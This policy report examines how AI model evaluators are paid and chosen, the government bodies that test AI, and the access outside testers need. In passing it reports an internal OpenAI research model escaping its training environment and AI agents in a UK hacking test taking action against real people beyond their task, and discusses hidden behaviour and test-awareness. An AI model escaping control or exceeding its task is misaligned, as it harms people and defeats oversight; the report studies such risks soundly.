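The experiment is strong evidence that testers respond to who chooses them and who checks their work. It is weaker evidence that the same reforms would work for AI, because an auditor measuring smoke has a standard instrument and a legal limit, and only some AI tests are similar. If a laboratory says that a model answered 94 per cent of 2,000 questions correctly, a second laboratory can check this for very little money by asking the same version a few hundred of those questions. Back-checking a two-month search for hidden behaviour is much harder, since a second team could miss what the first found even if it worked honestly.

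### Security laboratories and defence assessors

Governments already let vendors pay for many security checks. Under the Common Criteria, the Orange Book's international successor, the vendor of a product such as a firewall chooses a licensed commercial laboratory and pays it to evaluate the product. This arrangement relieved government evaluators of much of the work.

Ross Anderson, who applied the lemons argument to software, objected that vendors would look for the most lenient laboratory. A laboratory can lose its licence for careless work, but that threat matters only if somebody discovers the carelessness. In the United States, an office run by the National Security Agency reviews the laboratories' work before issuing a certificate. It has also narrowed their discretion by publishing profiles that specify which tests each type of product must pass. The profiles make a lenient test harder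 to arrange, but they also let vendors prepare for the tests.

The Pentagon has a similar arrangement, called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, for checking how its contractors protect sensitive information on their own networks. Contractors assess themselves at the lowest level, many must hire an accredited assessor at the middle level, and government staff do the assessments at the highest level. Assessors can't certify a company they recently helped prepare, which removes one conflict of interest, but the contractor still chooses and pays the assessor. The certificate covers only the contractor's network, not the accuracy of any model the contractor supplies.

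### The cloud assessors who spoke in private

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of GSA, reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. It relies partly on outside assessors whom the vendor hires and pays, and the Defense Department uses such assessors too, ProPublica reported. In March 2026 ProPublica described how vendor-paid assessment worked for Government Community Cloud High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data.

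FedRAMP began its review in 2020 and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such details. Microsoft found the request too difficult and later sent a paper that didn't show where encryption began and ended.

Microsoft had hired first Coalfire and then Kratos as assessors. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately admitted that it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP evidently understood that being paid by the vendor could keep a tester quiet, because it had encouraged assessors to share confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to raise with their clients or include in their official reports.

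Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft gave it all the required diagrams. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings it wanted. GSA says the system creates no inherent conflict for professional assessors, and that they should report problems formally so the vendor can fix them. The account of what the two firms said comes from one unnamed reviewer, but other people who had worked with FedRAMP confirmed that the back channel existed and said it revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed.

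FedRAMP's own reviewers, whom Microsoft did not pay, were much blunter. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review, the programme ended the process and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. A new team resumed the review in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the service anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks.

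It did so largely because federal agencies were already using the service. The Justice Department had adopted it in early 2020, before FedRAMP's review, and later pressed for its approval. Changing who paid Coalfire and Kratos might have produced more candid reports, but FedRAMP would still have lacked the diagrams, and the service would have been just as hard to remove. Governments should get test results before thousands of people depend on a product, so that they can act on a bad one.

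### How AI evaluators earn their money

The best-known private evaluators of frontier models are small organisations with different sources of income. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and the risks they pose, is funded by donations. Its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, said it had not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. METR also refuses donations from those companies' employees or made at their direction.

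METR does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units by which companies charge for model use. The tokens save it money, but the access probably creates more pressure. An evaluator that specialises in frontier models has little to do if OpenAI and Anthropic stop giving it access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that testers may avoid damaging findings to protect their access to future models. In the earlier example, a laboratory that charged nothing would still lose by being honest if a bad report halved its chance of seeing the next model.

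Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, has become more commercial. While it was a non-profit project, it received a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It also set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents.

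Selling products could make Apollo Research less dependent on donors and pay for better research. But Apollo might also test the models of an AI company that buys its monitoring software, and a harsh report could then lose Apollo a sale. Having separate teams for products and testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because both teams bring in income for the same company. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* commits Apollo to helping prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. Buyers would have more reason to rely on this sensible promise if Apollo also published how much each AI company pays it.

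Donor funding also has weaknesses. Donors can lose interest, and an evaluator may choose subjects that appeal to donors over the dull tests a military buyer needs. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide much of the money for outside evaluations. A few decisions by those funders could therefore change what gets tested across the industry.

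### What the auditing proposal asks for

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the fullest recent proposal for improving these arrangements. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also co-wrote the earlier paper on how competition affects AI safety, and now works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, though the proposal would restrict how those organisations earn money.

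Brundage and colleagues propose that a tester's fee should never depend on its findings. They recognise that this isn't enough, since a tester may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They would also make testers disclose their financial ties, separate testing from consulting, and wait before moving staff to or from the companies they test. Lead auditors could not directly hold shares in a company they audit. An outside body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

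They also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries commonly set the warning level at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's income from a single client. That would be hard to apply to a specialist in frontier AI, because a firm that earned all its income equally from five vendors would get 20 per cent from each. It could take on other clients, but it might then have less time for frontier models.

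Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the vendor pay the tester: insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-risk sectors and an industry-wide levy. They don't choose among these because they found little evidence on how well they work, but they called for progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from direct dependence on vendors.

Insurers are an attractive choice for commercial AI because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They are less suited to military AI, where a mission may fail without producing a claim they have to pay.

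### The case for letting vendors pay

Critics tend to overlook the practical advantages of having vendors pay for testing. Taxpayers avoid the initial bill, and the company that sells a complicated product covers the cost of testing it. If one vendor's system needs $5 million of tests and a competitor's needs $1 million, the difference can show up in their prices, which gives both a reason to build systems that are easier to check.

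Vendor-paid testing can also expand faster than a public budget. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and $10 million a year, its smallest budget in a decade, while the government is encouraging agencies to adopt more AI. A programme of that size can't examine every product in detail. Private laboratories can hire more staff as vendors order more tests, although they can't instantly find or train experts who know how to examine a frontier model.

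Vendors also have a legitimate reason to pay specialists to attack their models before launch, because they want to learn about faults while they can still fix them. The specialists who find the most faults may well get the next contract. But when the same report goes to a customer, the vendor benefits from a short list of faults. A buyer should therefore encourage vendors to commission private tests during development, but rely on a different tester when deciding whether to accept the system.

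Supporters of vendor payment can also argue that testers have a reputation to protect. If a laboratory passes a dangerous system, buyers may stop trusting its certificates, and vendors will then stop paying for them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They say reputation should matter more in a market with few testers, but that reports in concentrated American markets have still been unreliable when regulators were not attentive enough.

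Reputation keeps testers careful only if buyers find out which testers were wrong. A wartime targeting system is secret and rarely used, so a careless tester can keep its good reputation, as can the vendor.

### Paying into a pool

A government can keep most of these advantages by letting vendors pay for the tests without letting them choose the testers. Vendors would pay into a common fund, and someone with no stake in the sale would assign a qualified tester to each system. The main arrangements differ on both points:

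| | The vendor can choose or refuse the tester | Someone else assigns the tester |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor pays | Federal cloud assessors; Common Criteria laboratories | A pool funded by vendors |
| Someone else pays | METR's voluntary assessments | The new system in the Gujarat experiment |

In Gujarat the money came from funds the researchers had raised, so the experiment did not test whether a levy on the plants would work. But an auditor's incentives depend on whether the plant can reward or punish it, and the plant can't do either through a compulsory payment into a common fund. A vendor-funded pool should therefore produce similar honesty if the vendors can't control its budget.

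Suppose a government wants to test 20 new model versions a year at $2 million each, and to pay a second tester $1 million each time to repeat part of the work on one version in five. The pool would need $44 million a year. If vendors sell the government $2 billion of AI a year, a 2.2 per cent levy on those sales would cover it. A company with a $5 million contract would pay $110,000, which it could afford far more easily than the $2 million cost of a full test.

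A 2.2 per cent levy on sales would raise only about two cents per agency from deals like the one that gave agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. The government could charge a minimum fee per model, or base the levy on the ordinary commercial price. Even if vendors passed part of the levy on to taxpayers, the tests would be more trustworthy because the vendor could not use the payment to influence the tester.

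The pool must also pay testers enough to do the work properly. Under the old system in Gujarat, the usual fee was too low to cover an honest audit. An AI pool that always chose the cheapest tester would have the same problem, even without corruption. A fixed fee, with a bonus for results that a second tester can reproduce, would give testers a better reason to be careful.

Assigning a new tester every time would waste effort, because each one would need months to learn how a complicated model and its safeguards work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where the tester has to invest in learning about the client. A two- or three-year term would allow this, provided the vendor could not end it early or choose the next tester. A vendor should be able to object to a tester that also works for a competitor, but if it could object without limit, it could in effect choose its own tester.

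The hardest practical problem is the shortage of testers. Choosing among three firms by lottery does little to protect their independence if a vendor can offer all three consulting work or hire their best people. The restrictions on consulting and staff moves that Brundage and colleagues propose would still matter if testers were assigned at random from a pool. To make random assignment work well, the government might also need to pay for training or let several small specialists share a job.

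Whoever runs the pool will face pressure too. An industry association might keep the levy too low to pay for difficult tests, and the office buying the system might steer work towards testers who finish quickly. Government testing bodies could run the pool or do some of the testing, but they answer to politicians. It would be safest to fix the levy and the method of assigning tests in advance, and to publish at least the number of tests and failures so that outsiders could see if either fell sharply. Long-term research into better testing methods would need a separate budget, because urgent tests would otherwise tend to use up the money.

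## Who tests AI systems independently for governments today?

Governments already employ testers who take no money from vendors, and taxpayers fund all the bodies described below. In the United States, these testers work for several agencies. Most of those assigned to frontier models study whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and far fewer study whether it can do a particular military job.

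| Body | Answers to | What it tests | Can it stop a purchase? | Recent staff or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (US) | Defence secretary and Congress | Whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions | No, but a major programme needs its report before full production | 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026 |
| CAISI (US) | Commerce secretary | National security risks of frontier models, if vendors agree | No | A draft bill would authorise $100 million a year |
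| National Security Agency (US) | Defence secretary | Cyber capabilities of frontier models | No | Classified |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (US) | Defence secretary | Models the Pentagon uses or may buy | It can decline to buy | About $10 million for testing and research (undated) |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Technology secretary | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards of frontier models, if vendors agree | No | £100 million in initial funding (2023) |

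### The Pentagon's operational testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after several weapons did not work as promised. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. An August 2026 letter published by the Office of Sen. Warren (2026) cites both cases and notes that the Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) adds the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that was far into development before the Army had a full test programme for it. The Bradley could not meet its requirements for weight, crossing water or troop capacity.

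The Army, Navy and Air Force run most operational tests themselves. The director's staff check that the services have designed each test properly and carried it out as planned, and that the data support the conclusions. For major weapon programmes, federal law bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test, except for work that the military plans to have them do in combat, such as maintaining the system.

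That exception could matter for AI because OpenAI has agreed to place engineers at the commands that run operations. If a command expected to have those engineers with it in a war, they could also take part in the test. The results would then be realistic for that command, but a poor guide to how the software performs for a unit that has to use it without the engineers.

The law requires a report on each major programme, but the report need not be favourable, so the Pentagon can buy a weapon that the director has just called ineffective. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* therefore overstates the director's power when it reports that no weapon can enter full production without the office's "signoff". The director's influence comes mostly from publicity. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the press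 covers the office's annual report and Congress pays attention to it.

Much of the Pentagon's AI falls outside these rules. Whether a programme counts as major depends mainly on its cost, and the threshold is well above the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 agreement. The director can choose to oversee smaller programmes, but only if the office has the staff.

### What the 2025 cuts removed

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. Published figures for its earlier size differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of them were filled. CBS News gave 118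 civilian employees, which may come from a different date. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave a total of about 94 staff, which is too low if 106 civilian posts were filled. A breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts, so it apparently leaves some out.

The office lost roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its civilian posts, based on counts from GAO and CBS News. By January 2026 it had regained 15 posts, for a total of 45.

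Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support, which had supplied another 100 to 200 people, many of them specialists at federally funded research centres. The office had cost about $377 million a year, and he expected to save more than $300 million of that.

He argued that much of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of good weapons. The services have their own test organisations, and the Pentagon said the change would give them "greater trust". Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed. He valued the office's reports but called the office burdensome. He said its scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense".

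Critics replied that the services want their own programmes to succeed. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, described the appeal of the cuts as "No testers, no failures." Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do the work the law still required, including an annual report that ran to 498 pages for 2024.

The GAO audit of June 2026 mostly supports the critics. In its breakdown, the posts for overseeing air, naval, land and space weapons fell from 62 to 17 and then recovered to 28. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, so the number of programmes per post rose from about four to ten and later fell to about six. (Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the office removed 90 programmes, but GAO's yearly figures indicate it was the number after.) Some of the removals were harmless because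 the Pentagon had cancelled the programmes or merged them with others.

Staff told GAO that they now had to oversee kinds of weapons they didn't know well, and that soldiers were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the data, had stopped. The workload figures are consistent with the staff's opinions, which would be weak evidence alone because staff rarely welcome cuts to their own office. According to the Office of Sen. Warren, the Pentagon had not given Congress any justification for the reorganisation by May 2026.

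Hegseth's complaint about delay deserves an answer, but an earlier GAO report suggests that involving testers sooner would be a better one than cutting them. A tester who joins at the design stage can point out a fault while it is cheap to fix. The report, published in December 2025, found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect leading practices such as this one. Warren and her colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had acted on none of the report's 13 recommendations.

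Staff at the test office also worried that the services could avoid operational testing by using a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, or other rapid prototyping. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier projects, though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The Pentagon's AI agreements are also for prototypes, so those systems could easily miss operational testing too.

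### Testing for dangerous capabilities

CAISI works directly with the companies that build frontier models. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

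Vendors often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that normally refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, so removing the refusals lets evaluators measure that ability. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The agreements are voluntary, so a vendor that disliked the results could stop cooperating. CAISI also lacks formal authorisation from Congress. FedScoop reports that a June 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would provide that authorisation and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

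Even a legal mandate for testing would be weak without enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before a vendor released a model. CAISI could not block the release, and the vendor could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A government could therefore end most of the testing by leaving CAISI posts vacant.

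The commerce secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. This role probably helps CAISI get early access to models, but an office responsible for good relations with vendors may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them.

In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI took no position on whether the decision was wise, but criticised the department for improvising with powers not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process.

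Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a separate process for testing cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the order gives CAISI no role, although it requires consultation with NIST's director. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified set of tests. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Vendors may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

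Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, but it also keeps outsiders from noticing mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who will learn the results. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also from Tech Policy Press, suggests a sensible compromise in which officials would keep the tests classified but publish the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review, as export rules already do with processor speed.

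The NSA has a further drawback for a military buyer. It is part of the Defense Department, so it answers to OpenAI's customer even though it doesn't depend on OpenAI. An intelligence agency may also want a model for its ability to break into computers.

The process may be less voluntary in practice than it is officially. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before a release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It also reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose their own auditors, they can still reward lenient ones.

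### Can the model do the job?

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities estimates the harm that someone could do with a model, while a test of fitness for a military task measures how well ordinary users do a particular job with it. A model could pass the first and fail the second, for example if it can't help design a virus but miscalculates how much fuel a convoy needs.

The tests even require different versions of the model. CAISI is right to remove the safeguards when it measures a model's capabilities. Soldiers, however, will use a version with safeguards and a connection to military data, and a fitness test should find faults such as a refusal at the wrong moment. CAISI would count skill at finding software flaws as a danger in its evaluation, while a military cyber unit would count it as a strength in a trial.

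Testing AI for military tasks has been neglected. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated memo, says that the Pentagon lacked standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and relied on pilot projects led by vendors. In February 2024 the department launched one such project with Scale AI to develop ways of evaluating models for defence. Scale AI was also building AI tools with Anduril and Microsoft for two of the military's regional commands. The Pentagon was therefore designing its tests with a company whose own products might have to pass them. The memo puts the relevant testing and research budget at $10 million and proposes doubling it.

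It also recommends testing people and software together. In a Pentagon research programme on air combat, expert pilots could override the software that was flying, but often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this problem, and better software might not have solved it.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is now mainly responsible for filling the gap, but the standard assessment that section 1533 requires from its team isn't due until June 2027. The federation's memo proposes that the office's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell attack models to find their weaknesses. The cell understands the technology, but the Pentagon set it up to speed the adoption of AI, so someone else should decide whether a model has passed.

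A newer NIST tool, the AI Technology Evaluation, could help test models on ordinary tasks. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Scores are more trustworthy when vendors haven't seen the test data, but the Pentagon would still need its own data for secret missions.

Fitness tests are neglected partly because they take so much work. Suppose five vendors each release four models a year. Twenty evaluations would cover the models' dangerous capabilities, and every agency could use the results. But if the Pentagon used each model for 30 jobs, it would need 600 fitness tests, many of them with soldiers and classified data. An office with 45 civilians could not oversee that many. The Pentagon would have to concentrate on jobs in which a mistake could kill someone, and rely on users to report faults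 in lower-risk uses such as processing travel claims.

### The British arrangement

Britain divides the work in a similar way. The government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the science and technology department. The institute tests whether frontier models could help people hack or make biological weapons, and how easily someone can bypass the models' safeguards. It depends on vendors' cooperation and is not a regulator, so it cannot stop a vendor from releasing a model or the armed forces from buying one.

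The Ministry of Defence has its own rules for military use of AI, chiefly a 2024 directive called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The directive requires parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers to oversee their use of AI, and makes the teams that buy or develop a system responsible for showing that it is safe and works. These teams know the job better than any outsider, but they also want their projects to go ahead. The same conflict of interest led the US Congress to create a separate testing office in 1983.

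### Paid by the public, dependent on the buyer

Public funding removes a tester's financial reason to please the vendor, but it does much less to reduce pressure from the buyer, who may have promised ministers or generals that a system will be ready by a certain date.

The American test office had more legal protection than most. Congress made it independent by statute and let it report directly to legislators, but the defence secretary, whose department's weapons it evaluates, removed most of its posts with a memo. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 2026 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. This gives legislators a requirement to enforce, but the secretary still makes the first judgement of how much is enough. A minimum budget set in law would be harder to evade.

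A buyer can also restrict who sees the results. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Warren and her colleagues. The law requires the office's director to give Congress an unclassified version of each report, and they argue that Congress always meant the public to have it. Some secrecy is necessary because an enemy could exploit a published weakness, but secrecy also protects the vendor's reputation and leaves the official who bought a failed system with less to explain. The Pentagon could publish how many AI systems it tested and how many failed without describing any specific fault.

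CAISI has less at stake in a military purchase, because it loses nothing if the Army rejects a model. But its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American industry, so CAISI might be slower to criticise a leading American vendor than a foreign one. A military buyer would be wise to get results from both a civilian tester and its own testers, and to ask why when the results differ.

### Research centres as assessors

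Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would address the concentration of power in the NSA by having the Pentagon designate federally funded research centres as third-party assessors for the tests under Executive Order 14409. Her candidates include centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

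These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon, so they could start sooner than a new agency. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on AI vendors for money. Liu concludes that they have no stake in whether a model receives the designation.

The research centres may fairly be called independent of vendors, but their sponsor may have a large stake in their findings. When Hegseth cut the test office, the Pentagon terminated all of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for that office. The institute's president, Norton Schwartz, told his staff that it could not sustain its staffing levels, CBS News reported. There is no evidence that the Pentagon was punishing the institute for a finding, but other centres could see how quickly a sponsor can take work away.

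Suppose a centre earns $5 million a year from assessing AI and $95 million from other Pentagon work. A report that angers the department puts the full $100 million at risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* praises such centres for combining objective analysis with a long partnership that keeps them aligned with government priorities. That closeness is useful when the government wants advice, but a liability when the centre has to say that one of those priorities isn't working. Congress could reduce the risk by paying for the assessments through another agency, several years at a time.

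Liu wants to leave final authorisation to agencies, as FedRAMP does for cloud services. But FedRAMP approved a Microsoft service that its own reviewers lacked confidence in, which suggests that this model is risky. Congress should also receive the assessors' findings, so that agencies find it harder to ignore them.

Her plan would also add capacity for testing cyber capabilities, the area that already has the most. The Institute for Defense Analyses spent years helping the Pentagon with operational tests of weapons, and it could probably contribute more by testing whether AI systems work for the people who have to use them.

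### Evaluators inside the companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the AI companies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, set out their aims in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft that followed would have evaluators test models before companies used them internally and before they released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two competing bills would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

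Testing models before companies use them internally would be a substantial improvement. The model that escaped from OpenAI's training environment in September 2026 was an internal research model, so a test just before public release would have come too late. On-site evaluators could also notice when a company skipped a test, which is hard to learn from the company's own report.

Government assessment is practical because there are few companies to assess. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. Ten evaluators at each company would be about 50 people. They would still be hard to recruit, since the companies they inspected would be trying to hire the same experts for much more money.

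An evaluator who spends years in one company's offices may also adopt its staff's view of which risks matter, or start hoping for a job there. The government could move evaluators every two years and make them wait before joining a company they had inspected. With each move, it would lose some knowledge of how a company trains its models, but a permanent team could limit the loss by keeping records and having departing evaluators overlap with their replacements.

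The commerce secretary would have the power to block a release, so a president who cared more about speed could leave that power unused. Timing is also a weakness, because although the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, several generations of models later.

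The bill would help military buyers mainly by making them less likely to receive a dangerous model. Evaluators checking a model against general safety standards would have no reason to test whether it can interpret sonar recordings on a submarine, so the Navy would have to test that with its own crews.

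## What access does an outside tester need, and what can its tests prove?

Suppose the Army uses a language model to work out how much fuel a convoy needs. A tester with access only to the version sold to the public could give it 500 fuel problems with known answers and count the mistakes. But the soldiers use a version that also searches Army manuals and follows an integrator's instructions. If that version makes twice as many mistakes because it keeps finding an outdated manual, the tester can find the extra mistakes only by testing the version the soldiers use.

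When the model doesn't answer a question, a tester who has a version without the commercial safeguards can find out whether the model is unable to do the calculation or is refusing to. The logs show which manual the model opened, and its written reasoning may show where the arithmetic went wrong. With access to the weights, the tester can search for behaviour that ordinary questions never trigger. The training data may show that the model had already seen the 500 problems, in which case its score is poor evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

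| Access | Questions it helps to answer | What the vendor fears |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does the standard product make common mistakes? Can users get round its safeguards? | Bad publicity; a rival training its own model on the answers |
| Deployed configuration | Does the system work with the military's data and tools? | Exposure of the instructions and settings behind its product |
| Version without commercial safeguards | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Misuse of a model that will help with an attack |
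| Internal logs and reasoning | Why did it fail? Did it notice that it was in a test? | Leaks of customers' data, and of methods that rivals could copy |
| Weights | Does the model contain hidden behaviour? | Theft of the whole model |
| Training data and records | Had the model seen the test questions? Who could have altered the data? What did the vendor's own tests find? | Loss of the recipe; evidence for lawsuits |

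*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model itself into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's answers, sometimes with its reasoning. White-box access gives the tester access to all the model's internal calculations. Grey-box access lies between the two and can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

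Those probabilities can save a lot of work. Suppose a model shown a picture of a bus has a one in 10,000 chance of writing "lorry". A tester who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the mistake, but one who sees the probabilities needs only one.

Even with a model's weights, a tester can't read off what the model will do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with arms control. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument gives a comparable reading for a model. The weights let a tester run more kinds of experiment, but the tester still has to think of the right ones.

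### Protecting the vendor's secrets

Vendors have good reason to worry about leaks. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study of the risks of giving outside testers access to models. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because a hostile tester could plant a flaw. Their ratings, which they call indicative, draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, a vendor, supported the project.

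Most of these risks are manageable. A vendor can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers run experiments through a controlled connection, or it can let them alter a copy that it later deletes. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms", isolated environments for examining sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members see a company's secrets but take no part in its competitive decisions. Hurel and colleagues say testers' passwords should expire automatically, since an attacker could use a forgotten account.

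Testers can also cause harm outside the vendor. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which their task did not include. The institute had given the agents internet access to mimic a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. Around the start of October it resumed most of its work with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A vendor can fairly ask for such precautions before it gives testers a model without safeguards.

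Testers also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, testers can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Vendors don't want to delay a release by a month, and the model may change in the meantime. A military buyer can avoid much of this conflict, because the vendor can sell the model to the public while the military's testers are still testing it.

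### Getting permission

Many researchers test released models without an invitation, which can break the vendor's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined seven developers' policies and found that leading companies prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Researchers who fear losing their accounts may choose safer subjects. Some of this evidence comes from informal conversations among people who test AI, so it leaves out people whom the terms had already deterred from testing.

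Longpre and colleagues ask vendors for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a vendor would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, which usually require them to keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least offer a transparent appeal. The vendor would not be the sole judge of good faith, and universities or non-profits could decide which researchers get access.

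Attackers may pose as researchers. The legal promise gives them little, because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because the vendor has to decide quickly whether many attempts to defeat a safeguard come from a researcher or an attacker. Vetting researchers in advance would help, provided the vendor doesn't choose only friendly institutions to do the vetting.

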